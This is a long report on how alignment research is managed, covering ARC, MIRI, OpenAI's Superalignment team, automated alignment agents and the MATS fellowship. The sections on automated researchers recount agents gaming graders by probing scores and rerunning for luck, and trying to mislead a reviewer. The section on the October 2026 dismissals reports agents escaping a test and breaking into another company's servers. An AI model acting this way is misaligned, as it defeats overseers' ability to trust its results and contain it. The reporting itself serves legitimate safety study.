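Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months. In a reply to Matolcsi, he writes that ARC now expects to explain everything a network does in a purely computational setting, such as a game of chess. If it can't, it will no longer be able to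 attribute the failure to empirical regularities. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, he says ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining a set of tiny ones called AlgZoo would be a huge milestone.

### MIRI's private research

MIRI wanted to clear up confusion about AI before anyone tried to build a safe system. Nate Soares, then its executive director, calls this "deconfusion" in MIRI's *2018 Update*. As an example, he says that at ten he could not make sense of how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and that the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about it too. By twenty he could think about it clearly, because later mathematicians had worked out better concepts. He hoped to make ideas such as "aiming" a powerful AI system at a task similarly clear.

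One result he was proud of was logical induction, a theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. AI engineers had no use for it, and he didn't expect them to have one. It excited him because MIRI couldn't have written down any such theory a few years earlier.

In 2017 MIRI began looking for a new foundation for AI, one that people could understand and steer more easily than ordinary neural networks. Soares admitted that the evidence of progress was mostly abstract arguments. He was encouraged that the work kept raising exciting new questions, and wrote that none of his colleagues expected it to end soon.

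MIRI also decided in 2018 to keep most new results private unless someone made a case for releasing them, because a better understanding of AI might help people build more powerful systems and it was hard to predict which ideas would. Researchers had been avoiding some ideas for this reason, and they reported thinking more freely in meetings where everyone had agreed to share nothing. Soares also thought the results were too undeveloped to help outsiders. He compared them to Michael Faraday's long laboratory notes on electricity, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations.

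Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism from other scientists. The comparison with Faraday makes private work look safer than it is. Faraday could manage without readers because he could find his mistakes by experimenting with magnets and wires, as Perutz could with crystals. MIRI's researchers wrote software to test their intuitions, but the results were far more open to interpretation.

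Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They thought it was moving too slowly to be finished before very powerful AI arrived. Soares did not know whether it had failed because they had carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard or because the theory was wrong. Some staff left, others tried to rescue parts of the work, and MIRI's other research continued.

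Few organisations admit failure so plainly, and MIRI deserves credit for stopping after about three years. But because most of the work was private, outsiders couldn't check which of the three explanations was right. Donors gave MIRI more than $6 million in 2020, and MIRI described its published research as unrepresentative of the whole.

MIRI changed course again in January 2024. It thought it very unlikely that alignment research anywhere would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and it noted that people had become more willing to discuss the danger since the release of ChatGPT (MIRI, 2024). It made public communication and policy its top priority while still supporting some technical research (MIRI, *April 2024 Newsletter*). Its objective is to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (Duleba, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, 2024).

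### How long to wait

MIRI's leaders gave up on their main project when they lost hope in it, without naming a result that would have shown them sooner that they should stop. ARC's researchers could always reject a single proposal by finding a counterexample, which any careful reader could check. They had no similar test for the research direction as a whole until they adopted the sampling target. Programmers can now test ARC's estimates and mathematicians can check its proofs, but whether any of this will help align a real AI system is still a matter of argument.

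Christiano makes a good case for doing such work anyway. He estimates a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. People would then have months or perhaps years to find an alternative in the middle of a crisis, and a theory prepared in advance would help them. Soares argued that early ideas often come from isolated people who can develop a new way of seeing a subject without constantly translating it for others. A manager who demanded quick results would get neither that theory nor those ideas.

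The danger is that researchers drift, as Matolcsi thought ARC was doing. When projects have a 10% chance of success, about nine in ten equally good ones will fail, so a manager can learn very little about the researchers from failure alone. What happens to the questions they postpone is more informative. The manager of the pair could keep a dated list of these questions and ask every few months which they have answered, which they have dropped and why. If some of the work has to stay private, the manager could show the list to one trusted outsider who would be willing to tell the pair to stop.

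## OpenAI's Superalignment team and the attempt to automate alignment research

Unlike MIRI's leaders, OpenAI set both a deadline and a test of success for its new Superalignment team. In July 2023 it gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It also promised the effort 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

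The Superalignment team aimed to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run a very large number of copies to do most of the work of aligning its more capable successors. To find out whether they could trust the system, they planned to search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal activity. They would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their methods detected the misalignment.

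A footnote defined success as convincing the machine learning and safety community that the team had solved the problem. This is a reasonable test in a field without an agreed measure, because the team has to persuade people other than itself. But that community includes people who disagree about which research matters at all. The test was also only a final exam, in George Heilmeier's terms, because the plan listed no result that the team should have reached after one or two years.

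### Performance gap recovered

The team soon had a number to work with. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to study how people could train a system more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of the people and a large model in place of the superhuman system. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. The score is the share of the difference that the large model makes up despite its poor teacher:

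Performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right, the large model trained on the small model's answers gets 75%, and the large model trained on correct answers gets 90%. The performance gap recovered is (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60), or 0.5. A score of 1 means that the large model did as well as it would have with correct answers, and 0 means that it did no better than the small model.

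| Task | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Language tasks, ordinary training | About half |
| Language tasks, with the student also rewarded for confidence in its own answers | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles, with the smallest teachers | Close to none |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10% |

The last row is the most worrying, because companies use such predictions to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that the usual way of training on human ratings would probably work poorly for superhuman models.

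The score made experiments quick, and anyone with two models could run them. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, repeated the work with small open models. The student beat its teacher on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve, but none of the group's attempts to increase the effect worked consistently. Even the reward for confidence showed only weak signs of helping in models that small.

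The number can also mislead. If the teacher scores 88%, the student 89% and the ceiling is 90%, the gap recovered is again 0.5, but one point of luck could turn it into 0 or 1. Nor does a respectable score show that the weak teacher was worth using. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) therefore adds a second measure, which compares the student with a large model trained only on the few correct answers available. The paper recommends using that model when it makes fewer errors than the student. In the first example, if training on 200 correct answers brought the large model to 80%, the manager should use those answers and drop the teacher.

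*Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that in image recognition, the share of the performance gap recovered shrinks steadily as the teacher falls further behind the student. Burns and colleagues found the same pattern in chess but not in their language tasks, so researchers cannot simply extrapolate the trend to superhuman systems.

They also pointed out two ways their experiment may be too easy. A large model may have trouble imitating a small model's mistakes, but a future system will know people well and could learn to give whatever answer they expect, like ARC's human simulator. The large model had also already read a great deal of text by people who knew the right answers, but no such text exists for things that only a superhuman system knows.

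The most basic limit of performance gap recovered is that its formula requires the strong ceiling. Calculating that ceiling takes correct answers, which people won't have for the systems the team was worried about. The metric is a good measure on a proxy task, but somebody still has to judge how closely that task resembles the real one.

### How the team ended

The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI, Leike resigned days later, and the company disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining 25 or so members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that it never received anything close to the promised amount and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more. The company did not respond to Kahn's questions.

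One of these people said that nobody had settled how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of it in the fourth year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing while it existed and still been on schedule.

Most of Kahn's sources thought the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. They said the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the trouble had begun earlier.

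After resigning, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and said the company had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They favoured rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn interpreted this as a shift in focus from theories about future models to models already in development.

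The team's closure is therefore weak evidence about its plan, because the team hardly had a chance to try it. A research manager who depends on someone else's computers could first get a firm commitment, as Heilmeier did from the Air Force. The manager could also ask for a fixed amount of computing time each quarter, so that a broken promise would be noticed within three months.

### Agents that raise the score

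Leike moved to Anthropic and kept working on the idea. In April 2026 he co-authored *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* with Wen, Qiu and colleagues. The team gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared what they found. The task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had done worst.

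Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

That figure is impressive, but the agents' ideas did not work equally well in other settings. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on new datasets. The best idea worked for both maths and coding, while the other worked only for maths. They also tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The method improved the score by half a point, which could have been chance, and they suspected that they had not applied it well. Still, a manager who had seen only the 0.97 would have expected a much larger improvement.

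The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They couldn't see the correct answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get a score back. They changed one answer at a time and learned which answers were correct by watching whether the score rose. They also tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. On the maths problems they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, and on the coding problems they ran the code. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

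Mervin Kelly would recognize some of what Wen and colleagues learned about directing agents. The agents did better when each started with a different, vague direction. When they chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few approaches. In less thorough tests, a fixed workflow made them worse because it pushed them into full experiments before they had run a small test of the assumption behind an idea. Detailed ideas written in advance also did badly. Wen and colleagues question whether research taste matters much here, since trying many different things may be enough. That is plausible when an attempt costs $22 an hour and a computer can grade it, two advantages Perutz didn't have.

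### Ten measurable failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner turned to faults that companies want to remove. They chose ten with public benchmarks: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a way to retrain a small open model.

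Each benchmark score measured how much of the distance to a perfect result a method covered. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root. A method that covers 40% of the distance on each of two benchmarks scores 40%, while one that covers 80% on the first and nothing on the second scores zero, though an ordinary average would give both 40%. This matters because methods that agents had developed against a single benchmark did not generalise.

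Most of the methods were variations on published ones. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones. When Chen and colleagues accepted only unusual ideas, the scores stayed about the same or improved, while open-ended audit results got much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

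| Check on the best methods | Result |
|---|---|
| A benchmark the agents never saw | Better than the original model on all ten faults |
| Petri audits, in which an AI invents new situations | Better on almost every fault and length of conversation |
| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | The improvement remained |
| General knowledge | Unchanged or better for eight of ten |
| School maths | Unchanged or better for seven of ten, but 10 points lower for reward hacking |
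| Following instructions | Worse for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them |

The first three rows are strong evidence that the agents had done more than learn the tests. In the last row, scores dropped for all ten methods. The automatic check passed every method because each drop was within the margin of error, and a manager who looked at each project separately would also have missed the pattern. If the drops were only luck, the chance of seeing ten out of ten would be roughly one in a thousand. Some of the tests shared a starting model, so the true odds are less extreme, but the methods probably did make the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

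Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. Giving the agents a researcher's idea to start from made no difference.

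A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, an agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. In ten, an agent copied the format of a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer (some cases involved more than one of these). None of the 39 became a reported result. But the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed tricks that the agents would not have recognised as cheating.

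In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, using about 60 hours and 2,400 training examples. The retrained model scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve the audit score, so the real difference may be larger.

Before paying for another quarter of the team's work on reward hacking, the manager could run five agents on the problem for 48 hours. This would cost about $960 in model fees, at the $4 an hour per agent that Chen and colleagues report. The manager could also ask the team to write hidden tests that the agents have to pass.

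### Can people check the work?

Carlsmith thinks evaluation will be one of the main obstacles to automating the rest of alignment research. People can train an AI system on their judgments, or keep adjusting it, only if they can tell good work from bad. Otherwise the system may cheat, flatter them, or produce work they don't know how to assess.

Managers already have to judge research by people, but they usually have good reason to believe that a colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer, and they can give that some weight when the work is hard to follow. They have less reason to assume this of an AI system, so they have to scrutinize its work more closely. Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research.

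Carlsmith proposes automating experimental work first and using it to improve the checking. For example, thousands of automated researchers could test ways for AI systems to help people evaluate arguments, or study how a model's behaviour on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones. He is cautiously optimistic that getting this far won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. He also expects companies to solve part of the problem because they want AI that can do reliable biology and engineering.

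One reply to Carlsmith is that ordinary science depends on conceptual judgement too. Two careful experiments can give different answers because one isn't measuring what everyone thinks, and repeating both won't reveal the problem. A related difficulty is that a person can usually check an AI reviewer's report of a missing assumption, but has nothing specific to check when it reports that none are missing. Carlsmith accepts that good experiments take conceptual thinking, but his category covers only claims that no available test can settle. He thinks the difficulty of getting AI systems to mention everything important is much the same in other sciences.

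Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could persuade people that a dangerous model is safe, even if no AI system is trying to deceive them. Somebody has to decide what a set of experiments implies about a model in real use, and human judgement on such questions is unreliable in ways that people don't notice. Other sciences correct these errors over time, but in alignment the correction could come after a company has released the model.

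Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose five tests would each miss a hidden aim 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it once in 100,000 cases. But suppose all five depend on the assumption that natural aims look like planted ones, and there is a 5% chance that this is false and every test fails. The risk is then at least 5%, which is 5,000 times higher. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share an assumption.

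Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to catch than human ones. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. That is a problem for the Superalignment team's original test, because a system can get better at convincing experts without being right more often. AI systems also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a secret test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.

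The 2026 experiments fit both views. Wen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations, and Chen and colleagues chose their ten faults because a benchmark could be used to test whether a fix had worked. Bowkis and colleagues make the stronger case about where experimental work ends, because the agents' tricks show how much judgement goes into a score that looks objective. Carlsmith's order of work still seems right, since it begins where people are most likely to notice a mistake.

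Bowkis and colleagues consider deciding which research directions deserve resources to be among the tasks that are hard to supervise. They expect that in a later stage of automation, people will be in the position of a funding body that reads the results of its grants. This is not very reassuring, given the record of grant reviewers.

### What managers already hand over

In September 2026 OpenAI described how its researchers use AI agents. According to Fortune (2026), the company wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In mid-August the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and most people used agents sparingly.

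Whether handing a task to agents saves time depends on how often they succeed and how long it takes to check their work. Suppose a manager gives agents 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours. The agents succeed at 46 of them, and the manager has to check all 100 to find out which.

| Time to check each task | Work saved | Time spent checking | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 138 hours | 25 hours | 113 hours saved |
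| 1 hour | 138 hours | 100 hours | 38 hours saved |
| 3 hours | 138 hours | 300 hours | 162 hours lost |

The reward-hacking team is mostly in the top row because it can run the code. The two people with a new definition of hidden aims are probably near the bottom, because judging an argument about their definition can take as long as making one. They can still delegate the coding for their detector.

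Fortune reports that several teams at OpenAI have stopped holding office hours for researchers with problems because agents now handle much of that work. This is efficient, but John Pierce learned what Bell Labs needed from such conversations. A manager who ends office hours may want to find another reason for people to talk.

### The October 2026 dismissals

As agents do more of the checkable work, managers depend more on what researchers are willing to tell them about the work that is hard to check. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, and OpenAI answered the next day.

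*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details.

The researchers deny mishandling information. Korbak wrote that the reason he heard for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, an independent non-profit OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing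 material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because neither side has published the messages in question. A company can have good reasons to punish a leak, even one to a safety organisation, but it can also use a vague rule to get rid of critics.

The effect on colleagues may be similar in either case. The three wrote in the letter, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), that messages about their dismissal had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". They are not neutral witnesses, and no survey has measured the fear. But people who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong will probably avoid anything that resembles it. OpenAI had given staff reason for caution before. In 2024 Kahn reported that departing employees had to sign agreements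 not to criticise the company or risk losing their shares. Altman said he had not known about that provision and was embarrassed by it, and the company said it would change its paperwork.

Fear of this kind can distort the evidence about a model as well as hurt morale. Bowkis and colleagues mention that an assessment of a model's safety may draw on surveys of research staff. If six of twenty researchers doubt that a model is safe, but three of them would rather not say so, the survey will show only three doubters, with no sign that it missed the others.

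A manager can't promise to protect people from the rest of the company, but can remove some of the uncertainty. If the pair with the definition are to have an outside critic, the manager should give them a written list of what they may share before the first conversation, and the name of someone who can quickly approve anything else.

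## MATS: weekly feedback to new alignment researchers

Researchers may hide problems from anyone who can end their project or job. MATS, a non-profit that trains new alignment researchers in Berkeley and London, tries to reduce this risk by splitting the manager's work between two people. The mentor, an established researcher, supervises the research and has a large say in whether it continues. A research manager talks to the researcher separately, usually once a week, and helps with almost everything else.

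Between late 2021 and January 2026, MATS supported more than 500 researchers, whom it now calls fellows. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* (2026), the main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and about 80% of fellows who apply for a 6-to-12-month extension get one. Getting into the main programme is much harder, as about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and MATS made about 120 offers (MATS, 2026).

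### Mentors and research managers

Mentors mostly discuss results and what to try next. Many meet their fellows for an hour or less each week and answer questions online in between. Research managers help fellows plan, get past obstacles, explain how their work would make AI safer, improve their drafts and apply for jobs.

MATS used to offer optional coaching, and the coaches rarely spoke to mentors. In autumn 2023 it tried a different system with fellows mentored by Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher. According to MATS's evaluation of the following winter's programme, a manager on its staff asked each fellow every week how the project was going, what was holding it up, what computing resources it needed, and whether they had feedback for Perez. Perez received a summary, which he said gave him "almost all of the value" of his own individual check-ins. Another mentor replaced group meetings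 with individual ones after hearing from the manager that fellows wanted them.

Fellows have reason to be careful with mentors, who help decide whether they can stay. But a fellow's manager reports to the mentor, so the two roles are only partly separate. Cameron Holmes, who managed fellows in London in 2025, writes in *About my Job* that managers remove anything sensitive from their notes before passing them on. Fellows still have to trust the manager to recognize what is sensitive.

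### A project from proposal to extension

Suppose the two people with a new definition of hidden aims joined MATS.

| Stage | Who judges | What they judge |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a project | The mentor and the fellows | Whether it suits the mentor's research and the fellows' interests |
| First experiments | The mentor, with questions from the manager | Results, obstacles and next steps, without a grade |
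| Research plan, about halfway | Outside graders, and the mentor informally | The danger (20 points), how the work would reduce it (40), and the planned work (40) |
| Final presentation | The audience, in 2024 | Content (50 points), importance (30) and style (20) |
| Extension | MATS | The mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the plan and presentation |
| Write-up, mostly during the extension | The mentor and manager, then readers or conference reviewers | Whether the results are clear and worth publishing |

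In the group run by Anthropic researchers, fellows have about a week to try out projects before saying which they want. The pair could spend that week running a crude version of their detector on a few existing test models. A week is too short to show whether the definition is right, but the trial could expose practical problems that wouldn't be visible in a proposal.

Over the next few weeks, the mentor would help them interpret their results. The manager would question their plans, perhaps by asking whether any result would make them change the definition.

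In *Research Plan* (2024), MATS asked fellows to write a plan of two to five pages and expected them to spend five to eight hours on it. Suppose the graders give the pair 18 points out of 20 for explaining the danger and 36 out of 40 for explaining how a detector would reduce it, but only 22 out of 40 for the planned work, because no experiment in the plan could prove the definition wrong. The total is 76, the median score in winter 2023–24. The low score for the planned work is the most useful feedback, and a manager who saw only the total would miss it.

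The grades are also only weakly related to mentors' opinions. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's data, compares the two on a scale where 1 means they rank fellows identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. In three successive cohorts, the figure was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06. The figure for grades and later publications was between −0.04 and 0.08. The analysis seems right to recommend keeping the plan because it makes fellows think, but not using it to measure the quality of their work.

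Mentors' ratings aren't very informative as feedback either. Mentors score fellows on technical skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* (2026) finds that a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in these scores. Good researchers may be good at most things, but a fellow who gets a seven for everything can't tell from the scores what to work on.

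### What managers have learned

Holmes finds it hard to push back on fellows' plans, and thinks deferring to them too much lets them down. Too much support and too little criticism early on can lead a fellow to run experiments that reveal nothing. Max Delbrück had the opposite problem of greeting new results with disbelief.

A manager's incentives may make it harder to criticize a fellow's work. MATS's *Senior Research Manager* (2025), a job description, makes the leader of a team of managers responsible for feedback from fellows, feedback from mentors and whether fellows complete their milestones. A manager who persuades a fellow to abandon a bad project in week eight could do worse on all three.

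People at MATS differ on how well a manager needs to understand the research. Holmes says a manager can often help by discussing "The Project With Alice" in the abstract, asking about priorities, collaborators and uncertainties. But 40% of mentors who had a manager in winter 2023–24 suggested their manager could have more research experience, and MATS decided to give such experience more weight in hiring. General questions are probably enough to improve a schedule, but recognising an uninformative experiment, the problem Holmes worries about, usually takes some technical knowledge.

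Fellows also want different things. Jeffrey Heninger, one of three managers who describe the job in a MATS recruitment post, says some need detailed technical discussion, others help with scheduling, and others someone to talk to about the strain. One experienced researcher in winter 2023–24 thought the meetings were mostly a poor use of time. In the spring 2024 extension, some junior fellows didn't know what to ask their managers for, and MATS concluded that managers should give such fellows more explicit direction. It also found managers more helpful in the extension than in the main programme, largely because mentors were less involved by then.

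### What the outcomes show

MATS publishes far more about its results than most research organisations, including unfavourable ones. Five months after the spring 2024 extension, 3 of the 18 fellows who answered its questions had no job, and MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a leading AI company and succeeded. About 75% of fellows had published their results in some form, such as a conference paper, a blog post or code.

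In a 2024 survey of alumni of its first four programmes, MATS found that 78% of respondents were working on alignment, either in a job or independently. Only 72 people responded, or 46% of those alumni. The share among all of them could therefore be anywhere from about 36%, if no non-respondents were working on alignment, to about 90%, if all of them were. MATS has since reported that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety or security.

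Even an exact figure wouldn't show how much MATS contributed, because it selects people who are already able and interested. Of the winter 2023–24 fellows, 37% said they would otherwise have spent those months on alignment research. A better test, as with Warren Weaver's grants, would be to follow the people who narrowly missed out. MATS put about 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026, so it could start with those who never got in.

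Jobs and publications don't show that the research was good either. In the 2024 survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, but the most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum that doesn't require peer review. After the summer 2023 programme, MATS staff thought that one to five fellows might account for most of its impact. An average satisfaction score can't identify those fellows, and staff thought it would take 3 to 12 months to judge the programme's impact.

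Pressure to publish may also affect which projects fellows choose. In winter 2023–24, fewer fellows were worried about their publication record at the end of the program than at the start. MATS thinks this is because they chose publishable projects and changed direction less often than the previous summer's fellows. That is good for their careers, but the pair with the definition might learn more by spending the ten weeks finding out that they need a different definition.

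### The shortage of managers

80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) describes research management as a substantial bottleneck. The claim is based on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS and therefore has to hire managers. A plausible explanation is that the job takes some knowledge of alignment, management experience and skill with people, and most people who care about alignment would rather do research than manage it. MATS's current job advertisement, *Research Manager* (2026), offers $130,000 to $180,000 a year in Berkeley.

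The independent evidence is mostly about a different shortage, that of senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. MATS found this shortage in late 2025 when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Meanwhile, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in the field in 2026. A research manager can take over some of a supervisor's work but can't replace the supervisor's knowledge of the research.

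In winter 2023–24, the typical fellow's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them, or 20 hours over the ten weeks. The typical mentor gained about four productive hours from research management in that period, a fifth of the time needed to mentor another fellow. The main benefit of research management therefore has to come from fellows getting more done.

Daniel Filan, another of the managers in the recruitment post, makes that case with a calculation. Fellows estimate that research management helps them get 18% more done on average, so a manager with six fellows would add 6 × 18%, or slightly more than one fellow's work. Filan thinks it plausible but not obvious that these estimates can be taken at face value. The typical fellow in winter 2023–24 reported 10%, and at that rate the manager would add only 0.6 of a fellow's work.

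Mentors have not always been the main constraint on MATS. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, while MATS expected to have room for 80. Some of those mentors may not have been good enough, but more managers alone would not have made room for the other 143 fellows.

### Copying a mentor's taste

The people MATS interviewed considered research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind teaches it largely through practice. He has asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem and show him what they found. For winter 2023–24 he took 30 people into a training course, where they watched him do research and worked on problems together. They then had two weeks to do a project in pairs, and he chose ten people mainly by how well they did. This let him see how they responded to results, which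 he couldn't have learned from a written proposal.

Fellows also learn taste by talking to their mentors. One alumnus said the most valuable part of MATS was "rapidly internalizing the world-models" of experienced researchers. Adopting their views is efficient if those researchers are right. Nanda's course, for example, included lectures on sparse autoencoders, which his team later gave lower priority after testing them. Fellows who had only copied the team's earlier enthusiasm would have had no reason to change their minds.

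A fellow who copies a mentor's taste can do well at MATS whether or not that taste is good. Mentors choose among applicants, usually shape the project, rate the fellow and endorse the extension. Employers then rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they know. Graders who don't know the fellow's identity provide a partial check, but earlier research plan grades were almost unrelated to later publications.

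MATS has tried testing research taste directly. In 2026, 393 applicants took an exercise assessing an imaginary research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* (2026) reports that mentors ranked 47% of those who exceeded expectations on the exercise as candidates for a place, compared with 12% of those who fell below expectations. This shows that test results partly match mentors' rankings, though mentors may have seen the results. It doesn't show that either the test or the mentors can identify good research. The 24 applicants whom MATS marked as having cheated with AI tools scored as well on average as the top group.

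MATS tries not to rely on a single school of thought. It consults experts with different views when choosing mentors, and after winter 2023–24 it decided to reduce the share of interpretability projects. Fellows therefore learn a wider range of tastes, but this doesn't show which tastes are good.

Predictions could help with that. Suppose a fellow and a mentor separately predict the results of 40 experiments at the start of the programme and 40 at the end, each with two possible outcomes. At the start, the fellow agrees with the mentor 24 times and is right 22 times. At the end, the fellow agrees 34 times but is still right only 22 times. The fellow has learned to think like the mentor without getting better at predicting experiments. If the mentor is also right only 22 times, the manager has a reason to ask for a second opinion on the project.
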